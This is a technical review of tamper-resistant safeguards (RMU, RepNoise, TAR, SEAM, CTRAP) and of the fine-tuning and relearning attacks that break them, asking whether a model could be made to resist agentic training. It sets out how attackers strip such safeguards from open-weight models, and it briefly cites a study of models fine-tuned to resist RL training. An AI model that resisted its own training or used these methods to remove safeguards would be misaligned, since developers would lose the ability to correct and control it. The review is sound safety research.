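# What broken unlearning and knowledge-removal defenses predict for safeguards against agentic training

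## What would a safeguard against agentic training have to prevent?

Tamper-resistant safeguards are changes that an AI developer makes to a model before publishing it, to make it hard for other people to train the model to do things the developer wanted to prevent. Researchers have built them mostly to hold back dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more harmful. Other researchers have broken most of them, often with a little further training. In principle, a developer could use the same approach to publish a capable model that answers questions and does bounded tasks, but that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous agent.

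### What a release gives away

A language model predicts what comes next in a text using a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send text to the model.

That difference determines which safeguards still work. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds: limiting what the model can do, training it to refuse, putting controls such as content filters around it, and restricting who may use it. The last two work only while the developer runs the model. A filter is a separate program, so someone running the model on their own machine can leave it off. Monitoring also fails, because no traffic passes through the developer's servers.

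The developer also cannot take back a bad release of an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In 2025 the company rolled back an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

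So the developer is left with whatever it built into the weights, and a downloader can change those. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good outputs that somebody has supplied. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and training pushes it towards those that score well, so RL needs only tasks and a way of scoring them.

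Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources both require. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product it adds to the original. If the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, together they hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original.

### From tool to agent

A tool-like model is meant to answer requests or do bounded tasks, not to pursue goals on its own. If a user gives it a program that fails its tests, it suggests a cause and a fix. The user tries the fix and decides what to do next. An agent also does the user's part. It opens the files, chooses what to change, runs the tests, reads the error message, drops the idea that didn't work, and continues until the tests pass.

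*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) defines an agent as a language model that repeatedly interacts with an outside environment through tools. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds planning, reflecting on outcomes and adapting to them. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as a measurable property distinct from intelligence, with dimensions that include independent operation and persistence towards a goal. A safeguard against agentic training needs something like this distinction to hold, because developers can't release an intelligent model with reduced agency unless they can lower its agency without lowering its intelligence.

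Part of an agent is its scaffold, the ordinary software that feeds tool results to the model and lets it act repeatedly. Any competent programmer can write one, so a safeguard cannot rely on attackers lacking it. But a scaffold does not give the model good judgement about the next step, and without that judgement the model may repeat itself, misread results or stop early. Agentic training teaches this judgement, using SFT or RL to train a model to pursue goals over many steps by using tools and reacting to results.

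One route is SFT on trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results on a task. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model must prove, in the proof-checking language Lean, that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) never reduces. The model first works out informally why the numerator and denominator share no factor. It then searches a library of theorems for one that would turn this argument into a formal proof, picks a theorem from the results whose form fits, and writes the proof.

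Trajectories can also lack written reasoning. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on records of instructions, tool calls and tool results. With or without reasoning, someone has to obtain the records, most easily from a model that is already an agent. *RedAct* (2026) treats published trajectories as a leak because they expose procedural knowledge that others can reuse.

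The other route is RL on tasks. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, break it into four stages. The environment draws a task, the model makes a group of attempts at it, a reward function scores each attempt, and an update shifts the weights. In the common variant they use, the update weights each attempt by its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the score of attempt i and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose the model tries four times to repair a program and succeeds once, for scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training makes the successful sequence of steps more likely. If all four attempts fail, every numerator is zero and the task teaches nothing. RL therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds. An attacker whose model never does can start with SFT on some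 trajectories and switch to RL afterwards, so a safeguard that blocks only one route is probably not worth much.

### The attacker's aim and the defender's handicap

The proposal under test is for a developer to alter a capable model before release so that turning it into a working agent by either route takes substantial resources, while the model stays good at bounded requests. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) describes the general idea as a kind of immunization, in which the developer puts the weights in a region where small fine-tuning attempts do not reliably produce the change the attacker wants. It also calls strictly preventing unauthorized steering in highly capable open-weight models an unsolved engineering problem.

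*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender has the original weights and a sample of data from a forbidden domain, and produces the released weights once. The attacker gets all the released weights, has training data the defender has never seen, and chooses the training objective, optimizer and schedule. An attack succeeds if the resulting model scores above a threshold ε_f on the forbidden domain and above a threshold ε_u on normal tasks. The defense holds only if no permitted attack succeeds and the released weights lose no more than a set amount of normal performance.

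This becomes a threat model for agentic training if long tasks with tools replace the forbidden domain and bounded requests replace normal tasks. The defender acts once, without seeing the attack, while the attacker can study the defense and try as often as the budget allows. The condition about normal tasks is meant to exclude attacks that ruin the model's other abilities. It hardly restricts an attacker who is training an agent, because the agent needs those abilities at every step.

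No defense can hold against an unlimited budget. Casper and colleagues say outright that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical hope is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, turn this into a ratio. A locked model g has a locking factor κ, relative to the unlocked model f, if

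C_T(g → p) ≥ κ · C_T(f → p),

where C_T(· → p) is the cheapest way, in GPU-hours, of reaching performance p on task T. They assume that the attacker knows how the lock works but cannot afford to train or distill an equivalent model afresh, because no lock stops someone who can.

How large κ must be depends on who is attempting the conversion. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four groups: ordinary users, who change no weights; skilled developers with LoRA and a single computing node; professional teams able to do full fine-tuning and agent engineering; and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The cost of conversion therefore has to deter the most capable party willing to share the converted model,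 and that party pays it only once.

Under the same framework, developers should compare a release with what people can already get elsewhere. This comparison is a problem for the whole proposal, because someone who wants an agent can start from an open-weight model that already is one. Resistance to agentic training therefore improves safety only to the extent that the protected model would make a better agent than the open-weight models already available.

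### Facts and skills

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives deliberate changes to a model's weights. Most of the evidence on it comes from attempts to take knowledge out of models. Unlearning is changing a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability. The developer typically uses a forget set, data showing what the model should lose, and a retain set, data showing what it should keep. The result may be removal, which leaves nothing to recover, or suppression, which only hides an ability that is still in the weights. A relearning attack, which is fine-tuning meant to bring back what unlearning took away, is one way to test which of the two the developer achieved.

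An agent's competence is a skill rather than knowledge in this sense. Knowledge here means facts that a person could write down in a sentence, such as where a particular author was born. TOFU, a standard unlearning benchmark, consists of questions about invented authors. An agent shows skill only when it acts, for example by noticing that a command has failed, working out why and trying something else. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) similarly distinguishes removing knowledge that came from particular datasets from removing an ability such as coding or elementary arithmetic. For a defender, knowledge and skill might differ in at least four ways.

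Examples of recovering from failure are spread across bug reports, repair manuals, chess commentary and novels, so there is no obvious forget set for this skill. A specialised fact about a pathogen, by contrast, appears in a limited number of documents, which a developer can at least try to find.

**Measurement.** The usual proxy for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Dombrowski and colleagues score it by checking which of the four answer letters the model finds most probable, so refusals can't hide its knowledge. A model without this knowledge should score about 25%. Tests of agentic skill have no comparable score that shows the skill is absent. Results depend on the scaffold, the time limit and the number of tries, and small changes in ability can change them greatly. If a task takes 20 steps and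 the model gets each one right 90% of the time, with no chance to recover, it finishes about 12% of tasks. At 98% per step, it finishes about 67%. A developer could see a score near zero at release and wrongly conclude that the skill was gone, when the model needed only a small improvement to have it.

**Practice.** An attacker can reward a model for a skill the attacker lacks. Someone who could not repair a program, for example, can still reward the model when the program passes its tests. Rewards can teach a fact only if the attacker already knows the answer and the model has few enough possible answers to try. In *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 100 steps of RL on 4,000 unsafe questions, with an automatic scorer and no example answers, got past most built-in safety training. That attack mainly made models willing to use abilities they already had, so it is weaker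 evidence about teaching a new skill. Keeping expert material from the attacker might protect a fact, but it would not stop the model from practicing a skill.

Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can limit harmful abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive cybersecurity. Agency looks like an even harder case because it draws on abilities that buyers of a tool-like model want, such as reading an error message, writing a correct command and keeping track of an instruction.

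Three of these differences seem to favour the attacker, and the one about measurement mostly makes it harder to tell who is winning. Cost may favour the defender, since good trajectories are more expensive to make than single question-and-answer pairs.

### Why the evidence has to be borrowed

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test the proposal directly. Such an experiment would alter a capable model to resist agentic training, hand over the weights, and measure how much SFT or RL it takes to get a working agent. Several recent projects do only part of this.

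Huang and colleagues defend against agentic RL, but only where a company runs the training on a customer's behalf. Their method mixes decoy harmful answers with the model's own and checks whether the customer's reward function prefers them, which is impossible once the customer has the weights. It is also designed to preserve harmless agentic learning. Feng and colleagues build their defense against RL into the weights, but they too aim to block harmful answers while keeping the model trainable for benign tasks. Li and colleagues write of a "forbidden capability", but they test only against SFT, on TOFU and WMDP.

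Sakamoto and colleagues' lock would in principle cover agentic training, because it makes all fine-tuning harder, including for honest users. Its main resistance test measures how well the locked model learns to predict encyclopedia text. Two other papers have promising titles but a different purpose. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) makes an agent forget particular sequences of actions while preserving its ability to finish the task. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) stops agents from looking up facts they were supposed to have forgotten, while preserving their normal use of tools.

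*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied how models might misbehave in training by fine-tuning them to resist RL on agentic tasks. SFT on benign example trajectories quickly restored their ability at those tasks. The closest thing to a test of lost agency was accidental. Chung and colleagues studied a model whose heavy training in formal mathematics had cut its tool-calling accuracy from 89.4% to 4.6%, and training on 100 trajectories raised it to 83.8%. Nobody had designed that loss to last, so the result is strong evidence about undefended suppression but much weaker evidence about a deliberate safeguard.

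Knowledge removal is the area where researchers have built deliberate safeguards and seriously tried to break them. How far its failures carry over to safeguards against agentic training depends on their causes. Li and colleagues, for example, argue that unlearning often lowers a model's current score without shrinking the gradients (the signals training uses to adjust each weight) that let new data raise it again. That argument applies whether the data teach a fact or a skill, so we should expect the same failure there too. A failure is a less certain guide if it occurred because the attacker's training data contained the removed fact, since an agent can also learn by practice.

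## How do existing defenses try to keep removed knowledge from being trained back in?

Developers build nearly all of these defenses by fine-tuning, which is also how attackers break them. The two uses differ in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. An attacker restores knowledge by minimizing cross-entropy on texts that contain it. The simplest defenses raise the cross-entropy on those texts before release. More elaborate ones try to control what happens when an attacker lowers it again.

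### Unlearning with no attacker in mind

The most direct method is gradient difference, which minimizes

L(θ) = L_retain(θ) − β · L_forget(θ).

Here θ is all the model's weights, L_retain and L_forget are the cross-entropy on the retain and forget sets, and β sets how much the forget set counts. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model better on the retain set and worse on the forget set. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the model can always lower L further by getting worse at language in general. The retain term is meant to prevent this.

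Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, used this loss, gradient difference, as a baseline defense against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. They tested it on Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta that normally refuses such requests. The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Gradient difference made harmful text less probable mostly in the last few layers. The activations in earlier layers still represented that text in an orderly way, and Rosati and colleagues suspect this is why strong attacks recovered it so quickly.

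Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the activations directly. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it along with the WMDP questions. It has two terms:

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖h_θ(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖h_θ(t) − h_0(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The vector h_θ(t) holds the activations for token t at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h_0(t) holds the activations at the same layer of a frozen copy of the original model. The double bars with the exponent mean squared distance. The vector u is a random unit vector that the developer draws once and keeps fixed. The number c makes the target c·u large, and α sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Training therefore moves the activations on hazardous text towards one large, meaningless vector while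 keeping the activations on ordinary text where they were. Training needs to change only the chosen layer and the two before it.

Later layers can't process such activations properly. An informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describes the effect as flooding the model with "junk" whenever the topic is hazardous. When asked about drug resistance in influenza, the RMU model in that study wrote "The" twice and then many blank lines.

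The choice of data mattered as much as the formula. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues used research papers as the forget set and never trained on the test questions. They also collected harmless biology and computing texts as retain sets, but RMU worked better with general encyclopedia text, because text too close to the forget set retaught the model what RMU was removing. This makes the method harder to adapt to agents, since the retain set for a tool-like model would have to include single tool calls and short debugging requests, which are very close to an agent's trajectories.

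RMU's threat model excludes fine-tuning after unlearning, because a company serving a closed model can always run the unlearning step last. The paper leaves relearning in open-weight models to future work. When fine-tuning later defeated RMU, it mostly refuted other people's hopes for the method rather than the paper's own claims. Researchers still use RMU as a point of comparison. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on RMU and on a variant that adjusts c to the size of the model's activations, and it describes the forget set as holding unwanted "knowledge or behavior". The formula doesn't restrict the forget set to facts, so a developer could already run RMU on trajectories. It is unclear whether the model would lose the skill or only perform worse on texts that look like trajectories.

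### Noise at every layer

Representation noising, or RepNoise, was an early attempt at a defense that would hold after the attacker has the weights. It minimizes

L(θ) = L_harmless(θ) − β · L_harmful(θ) + α · L_noise(θ).

The first two terms are gradient difference again, with harmless and harmful question-and-answer pairs as the retain and forget sets. The new term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise:

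L_noise = KL( p(Z | X) ‖ N(0, I) ).

X is a harmful text and Z its activations. N(0, I) is Gaussian noise, whose values are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge. In practice, Rosati and colleagues replace KL with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is easier to estimate from batches of examples, and apply the term layer by layer.

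The reasoning behind RepNoise comes from information theory. If the model's representation of a harmful text looks like the same noise whatever the text is, it carries no information about the text for later layers to recover. An attacker would have to rebuild the representation, which should take longer than reconnecting an existing one to the output. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts RepNoise in a separate class because it targets whether harmful information is recoverable, while most other methods are only meant to keep the outputs safe.

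Rosati and colleagues tested whether depth matters by freezing some layers while they installed the defense. They then trained the model on 1,000 harmful examples and had a classifier score its answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). With no layers frozen, the score after the attack was 0.08. Freezing layers 20 to 31 raised it only to 0.10, but freezing the first ten layers raised it to 0.73, so a defense that leaves the early layers unchanged gives no protection. This is decent evidence that shallow suppression is part of the problem. It doesn't establish that RepNoise removed the information, only that it reached further into the model than gradient difference did.

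The same paper sets four conditions for an immunized model. It should withstand as many steps of harmful training as possible, perform as well as before on harmless tasks, resist harmful data the defender never saw, and still be trainable on harmless tasks. RepNoise met the third condition for types of harm that the researchers withheld from the defense, but only within one dataset. They report that questions from another dataset could break it.

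A defense against agentic training cannot fully meet the fourth condition, that the model stay trainable on harmless tasks. Defenses against harmful fine-tuning rely on the training data being recognizably harmful, but a trajectory in which a model repairs a program is harmless by any ordinary standard. A defense that kept the model trainable on all harmless tasks would therefore keep it trainable as an agent. To get any protection, the developer would have to give up some legitimate fine-tuning.

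### Rehearsing the attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), in which a developer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, checks how much removed knowledge returns, and adjusts the original so that less returns next time. TAR is designed for an attacker who has full access to the weights but can do only a limited amount of fine-tuning, for example 500 steps.

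TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge this is an unlearning step, which doesn't need to resist tampering yet. The main training then minimizes

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the set of weights that results from running a simulated attack on θ, and E is the average over the attacks in the developer's collection. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, measures how much the attacked model has recovered. L_retain measures damage to ordinary performance in the model before any attack, and the two λs are weights. One pass of the loop goes like this:

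1. Draw a batch of text from the hazardous domain.
2. Pick a simulated attack and run it on a copy of the current weights θ. In the knowledge experiments each attack was 64 steps of SFT. Call the resulting weights θ′.
3. Compute L_TR for θ′ on the hazardous batch, and find the gradient that would reduce it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for K attacks in total, and average the K gradients.
5. Draw a batch of ordinary text and compute L_retain for θ. This is cross-entropy plus the squared distance between the model's current activations and those it had when the loop began.
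6. Add the two gradients, multiplied by λ_TR and λ_retain, and take one small step from θ. Discard the attacked copies.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such passes. If each included just one full attack of 64 steps, the developer would run 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning and discard most of them.

The third step uses a shortcut to work out how to change θ. L_TR depends on θ′, which is 64 updates away from θ, and working backwards through all of those updates would take a lot of computation. TAR instead treats θ′ as θ plus a constant shift, so the gradient computed at θ′ can be applied directly to θ. The idea comes from meta-learning, where researchers look for starting weights from which a model can learn many tasks quickly. TAR uses it to find starting weights that make the removed knowledge slow to relearn.

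The defense's success depended on the choice of L_TR. The researchers first tried maximizing the attacker's cross-entropy, but the model learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps of the simulated attack, after which it fell and stayed low. This satisfied the defense's objective, but the attack still succeeded. They then switched to maximizing entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which is highest when the model spreads its probability evenly. With that loss, the defense eventually held through the entire simulated attack.

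This difficulty would be worse for an agentic version. Entropy is a sensible penalty for a question with one right answer, since a maximally unsure model gives no useful information. But an agent often has several acceptable next steps, and it can finish the task even when it is unsure which to take. The developer would need to penalize success over many steps, which is slow to measure and gives no direct gradient.

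### Making harmful training ruin the model

Self-destruction accepts that the attacker may succeed in teaching harmful behavior, and tries to make the model useless in the process. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built a version called SEAM, which minimizes

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · cos(g_a, g_b).

The vector g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful question-and-answer pairs, and g_b is the gradient on ordinary ones. Their cosine runs from 1, when the two point the same way, to −1, when they are opposed. The effect follows from one line of calculus. An attacker's update moves the weights by −η·g_a, where η is the learning rate (the size of each step). To a first approximation, this changes the loss on ordinary tasks by

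ΔL_b ≈ −η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b).

If the cosine is negative, the change is positive, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

The other two terms support this trap. L_ul is the negative of the loss on harmful answers, so minimizing it moves the model further from those answers and forces an attacker to take more of the damaging steps. L_up is the cross-entropy on refusals to the same harmful prompts, and it keeps the released model stable. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks no longer damaged the model's general ability. When they removed L_up, the model performed close to chance even before an attack.

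Minimizing the cosine similarity between gradients requires knowing how the gradients change as the weights change. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of these second derivatives would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. SEAM avoids computing this table by changing the weights slightly, recomputing the gradients and taking the difference.

The one-line calculation is valid only near the released weights, where SEAM makes the two gradients oppose each other. SEAM's loss does not constrain how the gradients relate once the attacker has moved the weights some distance away.

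CTRAP, short for collapse trap, reaches a similar end by looking ahead. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argue that selective unlearning fails because it leaves the model's general ability to learn intact, and that this ability is what an attacker exploits. Their loss is

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − α · ∇L_harmful(θ)).

L_align is the usual loss on safe and helpful answers. The expression in the second bracket is what the weights would be after one step of harmful training, where ∇L_harmful is the gradient on harmful data and α is the step size. L_collapse is the average of −log p(e) over ordinary conversations, where e is one fixed token, such as the word "error". Training therefore searches for weights with which the model behaves normally but would answer "error" to everything after a step of harmful training.

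The published evidence that the trap works this way is a little confusing. L_collapse, as defined above, should fall as the model collapses, but Yi and colleagues report that it rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning and stays low during benign fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that harmful fine-tuning triggers the trap. Perhaps they plotted a different quantity from the one they defined.

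Self-destruction is more attractive as a defense against agentic training than against training for harmful text. Someone who wants a few paragraphs of harmful text can put up with a somewhat damaged model, but an agent's errors compound over a long task, so even a partial collapse would hurt its performance.

### What the papers first claimed

These results matter here mainly because they show what each defense had withstood when its inventors called it a success. Later tests overturned several of them. The TAR figures come from a revision that already cites a critique of the method.

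| Method | Model | Attack | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, Li, Pan and colleagues | Zephyr-7B (also Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B) | No fine-tuning; linear probes and optimized prompts | Accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, and on general knowledge from 58.1% to 57.1% |
| RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | SFT on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates | Harmfulness score of 0.08 to 0.13, against 0.47 to 0.74 with no defense |
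| TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26 fine-tuning attacks, by default 500 steps each | Average of 35.2% on WMDP biology after attack, against 70.5% with no defense |
| SEAM, Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples, at five learning rates | Lowest harmfulness of the defenses compared; general score fell from about 51% to below 30% under the strongest attack |
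| CTRAP, Yi and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B | LoRA on 100 to 500 harmful examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data) | Best protection of the defenses compared, with benign fine-tuning preserved |

Only the RMU and TAR rows measure knowledge. The other three measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a model that refuses may still contain the knowledge needed to answer. In Rosati and colleagues' experiments, harmful fine-tuning did not add information about harmfulness to the model's activations, which suggests that the attack used what was already there. An agentic safeguard is closer to the knowledge case, because the developer wants a model that can't carry out long tasks, and a tendency to refuse them would be easy to train away.

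TAR's result was the most impressive at the time because its test attacks were about eight times longer than those simulated in training. But the method also lowered scores on general knowledge outside the protected domain by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it did much worse at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts got harmful answers from the TAR model 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. The knowledge and refusal results aren't directly comparable, since the refusal experiment used a different L_TR and only 100 passes of the loop. Still, the method gave strong apparent protection for one target and very little for the other, which is a reason to be careful about assuming it would work for a skill.

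SEAM's success depends on how a compromised model is defined. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and no attack in their main comparison achieved both. In a separate test, they built the defense from seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. The gentlest attack left harmfulness at 11.7% and the general score at 49.7%, which narrowly counts as a compromise by their rule, although the undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1%. They also tried hiding harmful examples in ordinary data. With one harmful example in five, harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model, and general ability did not collapse. That's a good result for the defender, but the protection came from resistance to the harmful training rather than from the collapse SEAM is designed to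 trigger.

CTRAP's test is the least informative about open weights. It assumes an attacker who uploads data to a company's fine-tuning service, where the company chooses the learning rate and all other training settings. The attack was not short, at 1,000 training steps (20 epochs over 500 examples in batches of 10). But the learning rate was fixed at a low value, and an attacker running the weights on their own machine could raise it.

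### Which attackers the designs can handle

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defenses against malicious fine-tuning, twelve of them from 2025 or later, into two strategies. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defender can try to prevent either one. Twelve of the defenses, including RepNoise and TAR, use anchoring, which tries to keep the model from learning the harmful behavior. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, use self-destruction, which tries to leave the attacker with a model that is no longer capable. The fifteen do not include RMU.

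The taxonomy also reduces the defenses' formulas to four templates. Each contains an ordinary alignment loss, L_align, which rewards refusing harmful prompts and answering benign ones well. The templates differ in how they represent the future attacker, and therefore in which attackers the defenses can be expected to stop.

The robust-basin template prepares the model for small disturbances:

L(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_c(θ).

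Here δ is a change to the weights or activations, Δ is the set of changes the developer chose to guard against, and L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. At each step, training finds the most damaging change in Δ and teaches the model to behave well despite it. Vaccine does this with activations, and SAM-unlearning does it with weights. The defense covers attackers whose training stays inside Δ, but nothing keeps fine-tuning within that set. For multi-step tool use, the data would pair requests for long tasks with bounded replies, such as suggesting one fix and then stopping. The penalty would be the model's loss on those replies under the worst change in Δ.

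RepNoise follows the information-removal approach, whose loss has the general form L_align − β·L_h + α·R_purge, where L_h is the loss on harmful answers and R_purge is any term that strips useful structure from the activations. This works against an attacker who has to reuse the released model's representations, but an attacker with enough data can train new ones. For tool use, the forget data would be trajectories, and the penalty would have to turn the activations into noise when the model has read a tool result and is choosing its next action.

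A look-ahead defense minimizes L_align(θ) + λ·R(θ′), where θ′ is the model after a simulated attack and R penalizes whatever the developer doesn't want in that model. Because R can vary, this template covers both TAR, an anchoring defense, and CTRAP, a self-destructing one. It also covers Booster, which penalizes the progress that one harmful step would make. The template suits attacks that resemble the simulated one, which is brief in all three methods, lasting one step in CTRAP and Booster and 64 in TAR. For tool use, the simulated attack would have to be a short run of SFT on trajectories or RL on tasks, and R would have to penalize how often the resulting model completes tasks with many steps. The RL version would take a lot of compute, since the model would have to attempt whole tasks with real tools in every pass of the defender's loop.

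Zloczower and colleagues call the last template a coupling trap. It adds to L_align a term that ties improvement on harmful data to deterioration on benign data. SEAM does this through the gradients. SDD does it through the training data, by teaching the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this behavior will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions. The coupling exists at release, but an attacker who keeps training can gradually remove it, as can happen with the protection in the other templates. In the same study, all 72 defended training runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with.

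For tool use, the forget data would be trajectories and the benign data would be bounded requests. The penalty would be the cosine between their gradients, which training would have to make negative. There may be no good way to do that when the two datasets overlap so much.

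## Why do a few examples, even unrelated ones, bring the knowledge back?

Training a defended model on texts about the removed subject may bring the knowledge back only by teaching it again. Researchers have learned more by training unlearned models on texts that lack the removed content. When the content returns anyway, it must still have been in the weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to abilities. If a model has truly lost an ability, training on data with no information about that ability should not restore it.

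### What recovery can prove

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. An unlearning procedure U removes the answer Y from the weights θ if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true date had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from the randomness of training.

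Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on some of the facts, T, and test it on the others, V. Since T can't teach the model the facts in V, any large improvement on V must come from knowledge that unlearning had only hidden.

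Although recovery shows that the knowledge was still in the model, a failed attack doesn't show that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts (T) might leave the others (V) hidden.

Relearning speed is weaker evidence, because it means little without a comparison model that never had the knowledge. *Lost but not erased* (2026) includes such a comparison. A speech model trained first on German and then only on French later relearned German faster than models with no earlier German training learned it. A defense that slows down fine-tuning could hide this advantage without removing the knowledge.

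### How far the training data can be from the removed content

Deeb and Roger assume an attacker who has part of the forget set. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and with facts the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large body of text. The facts were dates of 20th-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap. Deeb and Roger unlearned them with gradient difference, RMU, or training on random wrong answers, then retrained the models on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. Every method failed, with the retrained models reaching at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

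That ratio slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing already gives 25%. But if the original model scores 65%, a ratio of 88% means about 57%, which is far above guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the event dates.

They also checked that T wasn't leaking V. A model that had never seen their set of invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T. In their tests, unlearning worked well only when the model had first learned these birthdays by fine-tuning. Gradient difference and wrong-answer training then kept the recovery ratio below 35%, although RMU still failed. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes it easier to remove. Benchmarks such as TOFU, which fine-tune a model on invented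 facts before unlearning them, may therefore make a method look more robust than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

An attacker who has none of the forget set can fine-tune on public text instead. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use the term "benign relearning" for fine-tuning on harmless text that is loosely related to the removed material but doesn't answer the test questions. They unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, picked 15 questions, found public articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from those articles. They then asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10.

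With gradient ascent, which is gradient difference without the retain term, the average score was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning. In a separate comparison using LoRA for unlearning, the original model scored 5.92, three unlearned versions scored between 1 and 1.67, and relearning raised all three above 5. The judge rated how good and relevant a reply looked, so a fluent but wrong reply could have scored well. The result also depends on the test. Hu and colleagues recovered multiple-choice answers from a model unlearned with RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences about the removed material.

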